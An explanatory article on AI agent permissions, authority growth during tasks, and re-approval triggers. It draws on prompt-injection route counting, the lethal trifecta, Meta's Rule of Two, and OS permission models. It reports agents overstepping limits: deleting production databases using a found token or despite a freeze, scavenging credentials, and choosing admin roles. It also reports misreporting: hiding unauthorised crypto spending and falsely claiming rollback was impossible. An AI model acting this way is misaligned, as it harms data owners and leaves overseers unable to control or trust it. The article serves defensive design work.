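# Changes to an AI agent's tools and permissions during a task, and when they need a new approval

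## What can change in an agent's authority while it works?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools in a loop. It reads files, runs commands, queries databases or sends messages, then uses the result to choose its next step. Someone usually approves the task before it begins, and that person or an administrator decides which tools the agent may use and which actions need separate approval. These settings often change during the task, such as when the agent gets a new tool, a second agent joins, or someone relaxes a rule to stop the approval prompts. The agent can then do things it could not do when the task was approved, and someone has to decide whether the original approval still applies. Operating system designers faced a version of this problem long before language models, when they had to decide how often a program should ask its user for permission.

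Agents make the problem harder because they plan their own actions. In ordinary distributed software, a programmer fixes the sequence of calls in advance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent assembles the sequence as it runs, from text that mixes its instructions with whatever it has just read. The user states a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, but permission for one sequence of calls does not necessarily cover another.

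### The loop

The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, receives its tool calls, checks them against permissions and runs them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tool definitions. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool, and a single user message can lead to hundreds of calls.

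In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. With no further input from the user, the agent runs the test suite and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again and reports that they pass.

A permission is a rule that lets an agent make a certain kind of call. The harness checks permissions after the model requests a call and before the call runs. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the harness first runs hooks, which are the developer's own checks and can block a call. It then applies the deny rules, followed by the ask rules, which send a matching call to a function in the application that can ask a person for approval. Next it applies the session's permission mode, a general setting that can allow whole classes of calls, and then the allow rules. Any call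 that is still undecided goes to the same function. Calls approved by a permissive mode or an allow rule don't reach that function, so on a well-configured system the person sees only a fraction of what the agent does.

Refusing a tool call does not end the task. The harness returns a rejection message to the model as the result of the call, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The agent may still reach the same outcome if it has another way to do so.

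Larger systems add orchestrators and subagents. An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task among other agents and gives them tools. GitHub's *The agent loop* instead uses "orchestrator" for the program that runs the loop, which Bolin calls the harness. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task, and it runs its own loop. Some designs give each agent its own tools and permissions (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026, *Externalization in LLM Agents*).

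Many tools run outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard that lets outside servers offer tools to agents. The Model Context Protocol (2026) team reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the application that contains the agent responsible for enforcing consent and security policy. The companion document on tools adds that a human should always be able to deny a call, but it lets the application decide how to ask.

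An agent's authority also depends on its sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, network and programs it can reach. The sandbox may not cover every tool the agent uses. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to supply their own guardrails.

### Permission and authority

An agent's authority is everything it can bring about, directly or through the programs and agents it can use. A single permission can give it broad authority. Suppose an administrator allows an agent only to run the Python interpreter. Because the agent can write Python, it can do whatever any program it writes could do on that machine, such as delete a folder, read a file of passwords or connect to a remote server.

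The distinction between permission and authority comes from research on capabilities, which are unforgeable references that name a resource and carry the right to use it. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* defines permissions as the actions a program may perform on objects it can access directly. Authority also includes the effects it can cause indirectly, through permitted interactions with other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice may talk to Bob. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file even though he never had permission. Alan Karp gave a simpler example in a mailing-list exchange between Nicol, Karp and Miller (2026). A person who has permission to invoke a service that updates a database in response also has authority to make that update.

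Agent products have this gap. A developer who uses Anthropic's kit can write a deny rule against edits in a folder of secrets. The rule blocks the agent's file-editing tools and shell commands that redirect output into the folder. But Anthropic warns that a script the agent runs can still open and write to files there, and it refers developers who need a firmer barrier to the operating-system sandbox. The test-fixing agent above is in much the same position as the one with Python, because it is allowed to edit a source file and run the tests, which executes the code it has just written.

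Zhou and Zhang define authority as the range of resources and effects that an agent *may* have under a grant from the user. An agent that deletes the wrong database has exceeded its authority by this definition, but it had the authority in Miller and Shapiro's causal sense, which covers whatever the agent is able to bring about. The causal sense is more useful for deciding when to ask for approval again, because an approver needs to know what could happen, and the list of permissions alone does not show that.

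### Five sources of change

An authority change is any gain or loss of authority after a task has begun. It can come about in five ways.

1. The orchestrator adds a tool. Sometimes the harness does this on demand: Anthropic's kit includes a search tool that finds and loads other tools during the task, so that developers need not load all of them at the start.

2. A user or administrator changes the mode. In the same kit an application can switch modes in mid-session. A switch to the mode for accepting edits also lets the agent delete files inside its working directory without a question. Changes can go the other way too. If someone moves a session out of automatic review by choosing a model that does not support it, the session drops back to the default mode and more calls need a decision from the application.

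3. The agent asks for more. Access to online services often depends on scopes, which are named sets of permissions attached to an access token. The Model Context Protocol (2025) revision of that November added a way to obtain consent for further scopes step by step, as the need for them comes up.

4. An outside server changes what it offers. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server's set of tools may change over time, and a server that supports change notices should send one to clients that have subscribed. The set may also depend on the token that comes with the request, so a yes to a wider scope can bring new tools along with it.

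5. The agent finds a credential, or writes a program, that gives it authority nobody granted.

Adding a tool, switching a mode, requesting a scope and publishing a new tool list all happen at an identifiable moment, where a designer can add an approval prompt. The exception is when a server changes what a tool does but keeps its name. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that begins to forward data to an external service while its name and accepted arguments stay the same. There is usually no identifiable moment when an agent gains authority from a credential it found or a program it wrote. The agent reads a file and later runs a command, and if the rules already allow both kinds of call, the harness has no event that could trigger a prompt.

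In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2026), it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched the code and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. The company had created the token to add and remove web domains. The founder, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, did not know that it also worked for every other operation at the hosting provider, including deleting volumes. The agent deleted the production database and the backups with one request. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The company eventually recovered the data. Some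 of the details deserve caution because, as The Verge noted, they come from the agent's own account.

When this agent's authority changed depends on which kind of authority one measures. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, proposed formal definitions that separate current from eventual authority. The agent could read the file containing the token and could send web requests, so from the start its eventual authority included deleting the database, and whoever approved the task had approved much more than they knew. Its current authority grew only when it opened the file. Nobody changed a setting in either case. Because no grant preceded the deletion, a re-approval trigger, the condition that makes a system ask again after an earlier approval, would have had to fire on the deletion itself. Otherwise, someone would have had to keep the token out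 of the agent's reach beforehand.

Reading an agent's report afterwards is a weak check on what it did, because the report may be incomplete. In October 2026, an OpenAI research agent used test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report, according to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

### The invoice task

An accounts clerk asks an agent to check the month's supplier invoices and enter the results in a spreadsheet. The clerk reviews the agent's permissions, finds them reasonable for the job and approves the task. After the approval, the agent gains more permissions as it works.

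| Moment | What happens | What the agent may do from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The clerk approves the task | Read supplier emails, an invoice folder, bank details and contracts; write one spreadsheet |
| Step 1 | The orchestrator adds a web-fetch tool | Also request pages from the web |
| Step 2 | The agent starts a subagent | Also have a second agent check supplier portals |
| Step 3 | The agent asks to send email | If someone agrees, also send messages |

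Each addition has an innocent reason. An invoice may refer to a price list on the supplier's website, a portal may show whether a delivery arrived, and writing to the supplier is the easiest way to get a missing order number. It is quite possible that the clerk hears about only one of these additions. In Anthropic's kit, for example, the tool that starts a subagent runs without asking by default. The prompt at step 3 would then cover only the permission to send email, although the agent's authority has been growing since the start.

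The question is this: does the approval given at the start cover what can happen after step 3? It can be put as a comparison of two sets. Let *A* be the set of effects that the clerk's approval covers, and let *E*₃ be the set of effects that the agent can bring about after step 3, including those that run through its subagent and through any program it can use. The approval covers the new situation if and only if

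*E*₃ ⊆ *A*,

that is, if everything that can now happen was already part of what the clerk agreed to. Zhou and Zhang use a condition of this form to test whether a system's controls respect an approved policy. Software can check it mechanically, they argue, when the policy and the effects of each tool are written in a suitably restricted formal language and nothing can act outside the controls.

The clerk's approval meets neither requirement, because the clerk agreed to a sentence about invoices and nobody wrote down the set *A*. The approval could be read narrowly, as covering only the listed permissions, so that every addition needs a new approval, even an email that asks a supplier for an order number. It could also be read as covering the goal and whatever serves it. Zhou and Zhang lend some support to each reading. They write that several tool calls may carry out one decision of the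 user's, and that a new call within the scope of that decision need not require a new approval. But they also write that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it, and the clerk let the agent read bank details when it could write only to a spreadsheet. An email asking about an order number and an email with the company's bank details attached use the same permission, but only the first is plausibly something the clerk agreed to.

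When an agent asks for approval again, its work stops until someone answers. Frequent requests become what Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, in *The Structure of Authority* (2005), called "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes", and people pay less attention to each one, which makes their answers less meaningful. But if the agent doesn't ask, approval to fill in a spreadsheet can also count as approval to send the company's bank details to a stranger, in a message that nobody can recall.

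## How does one added tool change the risk of the whole task?

The clerk in the invoice task would probably have agreed to each of the three additions if asked about them one at a time. Many agents can fetch web pages, and many can send email, but the risk either tool adds depends on what the agent already has access to.

### Counting routes

The count covers one kind of harm: an outsider gets the agent to leak private data. For that to happen, text from the outsider has to reach the agent, the agent has to be able to read something private, and it needs a way to send data out. Planting instructions in text that a model will read is known as prompt injection. Let *U* be the number of untrusted inputs, *S* the number of sensitive sources and *C* the number of outward channels. A route uses one of each, so the number of routes is

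*R* = *U* × *S* × *C*.

At the start, the agent reads supplier emails, which an outsider can write, so *U* = 1. It can open the invoice folder, the bank details and the contracts, so *S* = 3. It can write only to one spreadsheet inside the company, so *C* = 0. A malicious email therefore can't make it send the bank details outside the company.

Adding web fetch changes two of the factors. It gives the agent a second untrusted input, web pages, and it opens an outward channel, because the address the agent requests can contain data that whoever runs the site will receive. Adding email sending then opens a second outward channel.

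| Moment | Untrusted inputs | Sensitive sources | Outward channels | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1: web fetch | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Step 2: subagent, before it reports back | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Step 3: email sending | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

If the email tool had come first, it would have added three routes instead of six, and web fetch would then have added nine. A read-only tool can also add routes. Access to a payroll folder would have added none at the start, but it would add four after step 3.

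The count illustrates how tools combine, but it is not a probability. It also depends on how one classifies each tool's contents. The invoice folder contains files that suppliers wrote, so it could also count as an untrusted input. The chance that an attack succeeds varies greatly between models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two agents with the same twelve routes could therefore differ in risk by a factor of about 200.

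The count also leaves out secrets that no single source contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) uses 1,000 harmless-looking tasks in which an agent can reach a sensitive conclusion only by combining the results of several tools. In the invoice task, payment dates in the emails and payment terms in the contracts might together show that the company is short of cash.

The subagent at step 2 is the reverse case. Suppose it can browse supplier portals but cannot open company files. It reads untrusted pages and can send requests out, but its own count is 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. An attacker who used a hostile page to take full control of the subagent would still find nothing to steal, provided that the main agent put no private data in the subagent's instructions and that the subagent holds no passwords for the portals.

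The danger comes when the subagent reports back, because its report may repeat text from a hostile page to an agent that can open the bank details. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a similar reason for reviewing a subagent's actions before its results go back: the subagent may have been harmless when it started but compromised by something it read later. If the report counts as a third untrusted input, the total after step 3 is 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

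### Why checking each tool separately fails

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved the general point with a very small example. An agent starts with some abilities, and rules state which abilities together produce a further one. The closure of a set, written cl, is everything the agent can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. In the invoice task, let *u*₁ be reading the bank details, *u*₂ sending a web request, and *f* sending the bank details to an outsider. A single rule says that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. Then

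cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁},  cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂},  cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

A reviewer who checks each ability separately will approve both and miss *f*. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and presents its application to agents as the contribution. Of 900 multi-tool runs from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a joint dependency like this. The closure is quick to compute, so a harness could recompute it whenever the agent gains a tool. But someone has to write the rules first, and it is hard to see how anyone could list everything a Python interpreter makes possible when combined with other tools.

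*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested this effect with skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. It paired a skill that finds targets with one that can act on them. No model did any harm with only the first skill installed, and the harm rate averaged 1.4% with only the second. With both installed, the rate rose above 90% for DeepSeek-V4 and was high for several other models, though lower for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

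In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same explicit harmful request and varied only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills and in 11 of 18 with the risky pair, so the pair did not make them more willing. This is compatible with the first experiment's finding, because the harm there depended on carrying a target from one skill to the other. In the second experiment, the request already named the harmful action, and the test scored only the models' replies. Tools determine which actions an agent can take, but whether it takes them depends largely on the model and the request.

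### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) gave the dangerous combination its best-known name. The trifecta consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into handing over the data, because a language model receives everything as one sequence of text and can't reliably tell its user's instructions from those in a web page. The trifecta is present when all three factors in the route count are above zero.

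Willison worries about MCP in particular because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found 121 MCP servers with a tool that takes in outside content, 149 with one that reaches private data and 89 with one that reaches the network. A user can assemble the trifecta from servers that each lack part of it. A single server can also supply all of it. Willison describes a GitHub server that could read public reports from strangers, read private code and publish changes.

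The remedy is to remove one of the three parts of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, or a way to send data out. In his posts tagged "lethal-trifecta", Willison recommends removing the outward channel, because that is usually the easiest to cut without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which went live in June 2026, limits outbound network requests. OpenAI's security chief said it was for people at elevated risk, since it removes some functionality. In August, Anthropic reported that none of 720 attacks had succeeded against its newest models with automatic checking switched on. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that such a check could stop an agent from running a malicious software package that looked like a normal part of the job.

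Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

The third property is broader than Willison's, because deleting a record counts even if no data leaves. If a task needs all three, the agent can start a new session with a fresh context that doesn't contain the earlier text. If it needs all three without a new session, Meta says it should not operate autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta also allows some configuration changes within a session. For example, an agent could collect price lists from the web while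 it has no access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to send data out before it opens the bank details.

The agent in the invoice task reads supplier emails and bank details, so it has the rule's first two properties from the start. Whether it also has the third is unclear, because it writes to a spreadsheet that the clerk will review. If that counts as changing state, as it does on a literal reading, the agent has all three properties before anyone adds a tool, although its route count is zero. If it doesn't count, the agent gains the third property at step 1. Adding email at step 3 then makes no difference under the rule, although it doubles the number of routes.

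### Reaching beyond the request

An agent can also exceed its task without being attacked. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens without asking for permission. Those tokens might have been meant for other work. In another Anthropic case, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. Anthropic's permission checker, a model that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person, stopped the second attempt, and Anthropic built it to block the first kind too.

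An agent that finds a working token has in effect given itself a new tool, as the PocketOS agent did. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there. The administrator role is a more extreme case because one grant can open both new sources of data and new ways to send data out.

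The route count misses some of these failures. In a third incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic says no hostile text was involved, so *U* = 0 and the formula gives zero routes, yet the report nearly became public. For mistakes like this, a better measure is *S* × *C*, the number of ways something private can go to the wrong place. In the invoice task, that is 3 × 2 = 6 after step 3, even if every supplier is honest.

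Anthropic gives no rate for these incidents. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) found a related behaviour, acquiring data outside the scope of the task, in all ten agents it tested. The rate ranged from about 7% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more of their tasks also tended to take more unneeded data, so some of the low rates may reflect weak performance more than restraint. Newer models may behave differently.

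### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the development platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. The agent also told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data.

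Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, attribute the Replit agent's deletion of production data to a sandbox configuration that was too broad. They discuss it as part of a wider problem, in which an agent's permissions expand as users click "always allow". Two accounts closer to the event support the claim of broad access, but neither mentions anyone widening a permission during the task. According to SaaStr, development and live data shared one database, so the agent had direct access to the live records while doing development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, likewise wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data.

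The freeze was a set of instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and SaaStr says that Replit had no way to enforce it. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, Lemkin withdrew the agent's permission but did not change its authority. It is less clear why the agent ran the deletion. When questioned, it said that it had panicked when queries came back empty, but a model's account of its own behavior may not be accurate. NDTV reported that Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

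As at PocketOS, a rule requiring new approval for added tools or wider permissions would not have applied at Replit. Replit instead limited what the agent could reach. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now uses a separate development database and, for most apps, can read live data only through a read-only copy.

### Would these rules flag every useful agent?

An agent that handles someone's email has to read messages from strangers, look things up in private files and send replies. Much office work requires the same combination, so a rule against it could flag nearly every useful agent. Meta concedes that its rule will be hard to apply to some uses people want, such as background processes where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

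Wang, Qian and colleagues provide numbers for this objection. They scanned 1,520 skills from a public registry for ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending network requests. Of these skills, 57.2% failed on their own. The 651 that passed form 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of those pairs failed. If someone installed ten of the skills that passed, chosen at random, the scanner would flag about ten of the 45 possible pairs on average.

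A human reviewer audited a sample of 200 flagged combinations, and the results implied that only about 18% of all those flagged posed a real risk. For the trifecta pattern, which in this scan left out exposure to untrusted content, 5 of 20 posed a real risk. Some of the false alarms arose because the scanner matched words in the skills' descriptions as well as in their code. A harness that asked a person about every such flag would raise four or five false alarms for each real risk.

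The best reply is that a designer can often handle a flag by narrowing one of the tools, instead of imposing a ban or a prompt. Meta's example is a travel assistant that may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, never addresses that it composed itself. It can still read the web, but it can't easily put private data into a request. If the same limit on web fetch held, the invoice agent would again have 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 routes after step 1. Willison describes a gap in a similar restriction in Claude that in July 2026 let a researcher extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

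Checking for an actual path through a program, instead of listing tools that might combine, can also reduce the number of flags. *AgentFlow* (2026) traced paths from prompts to powerful tools in 5,399 agent projects and flagged 238, or 4.4%. An audit of 100 reports found 27 false alarms. These paths are a different risk from the trifecta, so the rates are not directly comparable, but 238 projects are few enough for people to examine. However, the method analyses code before it runs, so it would miss a tool added during a task.

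Sending email is harder to restrict in the invoice task. Meta suggests that an email agent could write only to trusted recipients, and the obvious ones here are the company's suppliers. But the suppliers also write the untrusted emails, so one of them could plant a request for a competitor's contract, and the agent would send the contract to an approved address. To prevent this, someone has to check the message's contents before it goes out, which is Meta's other option.

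## How do operating systems decide when to ask again?

Operating systems tie the decision to an easily detected event, such as a program starting, five minutes passing or an app first using the camera, rather than counting routes. Designers also have to decide how long an answer lasts and whether it extends to other programs that the approved program starts. This inheritance matters a great deal for coding agents because much of their work is starting other programs.

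### Unix: setuid and sudo

On Unix systems, including Linux, every process (a running program) has a user ID. The kernel, the core of the operating system, uses this ID to decide which files the process may open. A new process normally gets the ID of the process that started it. This is a problem for tasks such as changing a password, because ordinary users must not be able to write to the file that holds everyone's passwords.

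Unix handles this with a mark on the program file called the set-user-ID bit, or setuid. When a process starts a marked program, the kernel changes the process's effective user ID to that of the file's owner, according to the Linux Programmer's Manual's *EXECVE(2)*. Most permission checks use the effective ID. The program for changing passwords belongs to root, the administrator account with full privileges, so it runs with root's authority whoever starts it. The kernel doesn't request approval for each run. Whoever installed the program made that decision once, by setting the mark, and trusted the program to change only the user's own password.

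The new authority lasts until the program exits or gives it up, and any program it starts in the meantime gets the same authority. This is a weak point because the less powerful user who starts a setuid program controls much of its surroundings. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* lists some of the fixes this has required. For example, Linux does not let unprivileged processes use chroot, a call that changes which folder a process sees as the top of the file system. Otherwise, a user could show a setuid program a fake list of accounts.

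The sudo program is itself setuid, but when a user types "sudo" in front of a command, it asks for a password before running the command as root. The user can then run more commands this way for five minutes without a password, according to the Linux manual pages' *sudoers_timestamp(5)*. Each use restarts this period. Administrators and distributors can change its length, and Debian's *SUDOERS_TIMESTAMP(5)*, the Debian 11 version of that page, gives 15 minutes. By default, sudo keeps a separate record for each terminal, so a password typed in one window does not count in another.

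The timer controls only when sudo asks for the password again. A command that is already running, such as a root shell, keeps root's authority until it ends, even if that is hours later, and so does everything it starts.

The approval also covers a terminal for a period of time, not just one command. After someone types a password to install a printer driver, they can run any other command the rules allow them in that terminal for the next five minutes without being asked again. An agent that runs its commands in the same terminal can do so too, even though the person had only the printer driver in mind.

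Those rules are in a configuration file called sudoers, where an administrator lists who may run which commands as which user. A rule can fix a command's arguments, but if it names only the program, the user may add any arguments. Rules that look narrow can be very broad. For example, most text editors can open a shell, so permission to run an editor as root is in effect permission to do anything as root. The Python interpreter in the first section had the same gap between permission and authority. An administrator can tell sudo to stop a permitted command from starting other programs, but this does not work with every program.

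### Windows: one prompt for each elevated program

Windows has asked this kind of question since Windows Vista, through User Account Control. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* explains that an administrator who signs in gets two tokens, a full administrator token and a standard token without the administrative privileges. A token is a record of the user's groups and privileges that Windows attaches to processes. Windows starts the desktop with the standard token, and programs launched from the desktop inherit it, so an administrator reads email and browses the web with ordinary rights.

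When a program needs the full token, Windows dims the screen and shows a consent prompt. The prompt appears on a separate desktop that only Windows processes can reach, which prevents other software from clicking "Yes". Users who are not administrators must supply an administrator's credentials instead.

Windows asks for approval when a process needs to cross from one level of authority to another, and it doesn't use a timer. An elevated process stays elevated until it ends, and its child processes inherit its token without a further prompt. Approving an elevated terminal window therefore covers every command run in it, including those an agent runs. spoofy (2025), a member of one of Microsoft's security teams, notes in *Evolving the Windows User Model* that the prompt comes before Windows creates an elevated token and never before a program uses one.

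Windows 7 reduced the number of prompts by letting some of its own programs elevate automatically. But programs without administrative rights could make the exempt programs act for them, which spoofy calls "a huge hole in the Windows security model". Users can also choose the "Never notify" setting, which in versions after Windows 7 keeps the two tokens but always elevates without asking, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control (Authorization)*.

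Under Administrator Protection, Microsoft's newer design, the user works with ordinary rights and confirms each elevation through Windows Hello with a PIN, fingerprint or face. Windows then creates a token from a hidden administrator account, gives it to the requesting process and destroys it when the process ends. The hidden account has its own files and settings. Under the older design, the ordinary and elevated tokens shared one set, so an ordinary program could change a setting that an elevated program later relied on.

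The new design also ends automatic elevation, except for startup entries that only an administrator can change. As a result, 23 programs and about 92 software interfaces can no longer elevate themselves. Users will see more prompts, though spoofy expects many fewer than in Vista. Microsoft tested the design against 79 known ways around User Account Control, and it fully or partly blocked 78 of them.

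Scheduled jobs can't rely on confirmation prompts, because nobody is there to answer them. Microsoft advises administrators to run these jobs under the system account or a dedicated service account, which gives them standing authority. Administrators face the same choice about whether to give standing authority to an agent that works overnight.

Few Windows users have Administrator Protection so far. Microsoft included it in an update in October 2025, withdrew it, and began a gradual rollout with the update described in its *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026). The feature is off by default, including in the yearly release described in Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026). In earlier documentation, Microsoft called it a security boundary and promised to fix any reported security bugs, but in the August notes the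 company states that it is not formally a security boundary.

### Android: asking at the moment of use

Up to version 5.1, Android granted an app all its declared permissions when the user installed it. Since Android 6.0, an app has to request what Android calls dangerous permissions while it runs. Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions* tells developers to wait until the user starts to use the feature that needs the permission. A request for the microphone then appears just after the user taps a record button, so the reason is easier to see. According to the Android Open Source Project, apps kept their existing permissions when a phone was upgraded from Android 5 to 6, but users could now revoke them.

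A permission normally lasts until the user revokes it. Android 11 added the choice "Only this time" for location, camera and microphone. This one-time permission lasts while the app is visible and for a short period after the user switches away. It can last longer if the app has started a foreground service, a task that keeps a notification on the screen. The next time the user opens the app and it needs the camera, Android asks again. If the user revokes a one-time permission early, Android ends the app's process so that no part of the app keeps running with the old access.

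Refusals can also apply to later requests. If a user taps "Deny" more than once for the same permission, Android stops showing the dialog for it, so an app can't keep asking until the user gives in.

Disuse is another trigger. If nobody opens an app for a few months, Android 11 and later versions withdraw its sensitive permissions. According to Android Developers, this has the same effect as if the user had chosen "Deny" in the settings. The Android Developers Blog (2021) announced that the feature would reach billions more devices through Google Play services, starting in December 2021. An app in daily use never loses its permissions this way, however long ago the user granted them.

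Android also groups related permissions to reduce the number of dialogs. Suppose an app declares permissions to read and write shared storage, and the user allows it to read. Before Android 8.0, the system granted the write permission at the same time. For apps built for Android 8.0, it waits until the app requests the write permission and then grants it without a prompt, according to Android Developers. In both cases, the user sees one dialog, and allowing the app to read also lets it get write access because Android's designers put the two permissions in the same group.

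This shortcut created a loophole because an app's update could move a permission the user had already granted into a different group. Android would then treat the new group as approved and grant its other permissions on request, although the user had never agreed to them. The Android Open Source Project's *DO NOT MERGE (O) Test that changing groups prevents auto-granting* checks that this can no longer happen. The flaw resembles the case of a tool that changes its behavior but keeps its name, because Android tied the approval to a label and someone else could change what the label stood for.

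Operating systems grant some permissions without ever asking the user. Android treats internet access as a normal permission and grants it at installation to any app that declares it. When such an app asks to read the phone's contacts, the user decides only whether it can read them, though it can already send data out. Under this rule, the web-fetch tool in the invoice task would have been added without asking the user, even though it raised the number of routes from zero to six.

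### Browser extensions: asking when an update wants more

Browser extensions are small programs that add functions to a browser. They are the closest precedent for a tool that changes after someone has approved it, because their developers can release new versions at any time. When an update to a Chrome extension adds permissions that would produce new warnings, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. In *Chrome is disabling the extension after update* (Vipul, 2017), a thread started by a developer whose extension had stopped working, Devlin Cronin explained that the purpose was security and privacy. According to another reply, the purpose was to stop an extension from silently increasing its own privileges.

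Chrome does not ask about every permission an extension adds. Many permissions carry a warning, and Chromium's *Extension Permissions* says the aim is to show as few warnings as possible while keeping them accurate. If an update makes an optional permission compulsory, the extension keeps working for users who had already granted that permission, but Chrome disables the extension for those who had not. Replying to Lobanov (2025) in *Extension new permissions*, Oliver Dunk added that Chrome shows no prompt if the user has already consented to something broader.

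Let *G* be everything the user has agreed to so far, including whatever a wider permission covers, and let *W* be the set of permissions with warnings in the new version. Chrome then lets the update through without asking if

*W* ⊆ *G*.

The test for the invoice task, *E*₃ ⊆ *A*, has the same form, but Chrome can compute its version because the developer has to declare one set of permissions and the browser records the set the user accepted.

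The drawback of this convenience is that Chrome compares only permissions, so it can miss a change in how an extension uses them. Suppose a spell-checking extension has permission to read every page the user opens. If an update makes it copy those pages to its developer's server using access it already had, *W* does not grow and Chrome does not prompt the user. Reviewers at the extension store may still catch the change.

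Firefox also asks users to approve additional permissions when an extension is updated, but if they decline, the previous version stays installed and usable, according to Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions*. However, Mozilla (2020) found that repeated prompts could overwhelm people, and that those who missed a request were left on old versions. Declining therefore carries a risk, because an old version may lack security fixes. Mozilla responded by encouraging optional permissions, which an extension requests only when it needs them, much as Android apps do.

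Firefox's approach works only if the old version is still on the user's machine. But an agent's tools often run on someone else's server. Once the operator replaces a tool there, a user who rejects the new version can't go back to the old one unless the operator has kept it available. For remote tools, the only practical option is usually to do what Chrome does and switch the tool off until somebody accepts or rejects the new version.

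### Ruling out gains

A system can also avoid having to ask again by preventing a process from gaining privileges. Since version 3.5, Linux has had a setting called no_new_privs that any process can switch on for itself. The processes it creates and the programs they start inherit the setting, and none of them can switch it off. While it is on, the kernel ignores the set-user-ID bit, according to the Linux Programmer's Manual.

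The effect is easiest to follow in the way Unix starts a program. One call, fork, copies the current process, and a second, execve, replaces the copy's program with another. Suppose a developer with user ID 1000 is using a coding agent, and the harness runs the agent's commands in the developer's terminal. Three minutes ago the developer typed a password for sudo. The agent now requests a command that uses sudo to install a software package.

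| Step | Ordinary process | Process with no_new_privs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Effective user ID 1000 | Effective user ID 1000, setting on |
| The harness calls fork | The copy also has ID 1000 | The copy also has ID 1000, setting still on |
| The copy calls execve to start sudo | The kernel sees the set-user-ID bit and changes the ID to 0, which is root | The kernel ignores the bit, and the ID stays 1000 |
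| sudo runs | It finds a recent record for this terminal and does not ask for a password | It cannot act as root, so it reports an error and exits |
| The installer starts | It inherits root's authority, as do any scripts in the package | It never starts |

In the ordinary case, the agent gains complete control of the machine and the developer sees no new prompt. The developer's only decision was about an earlier command. In the other case, the developer also sees no prompt, because there is nothing to grant.

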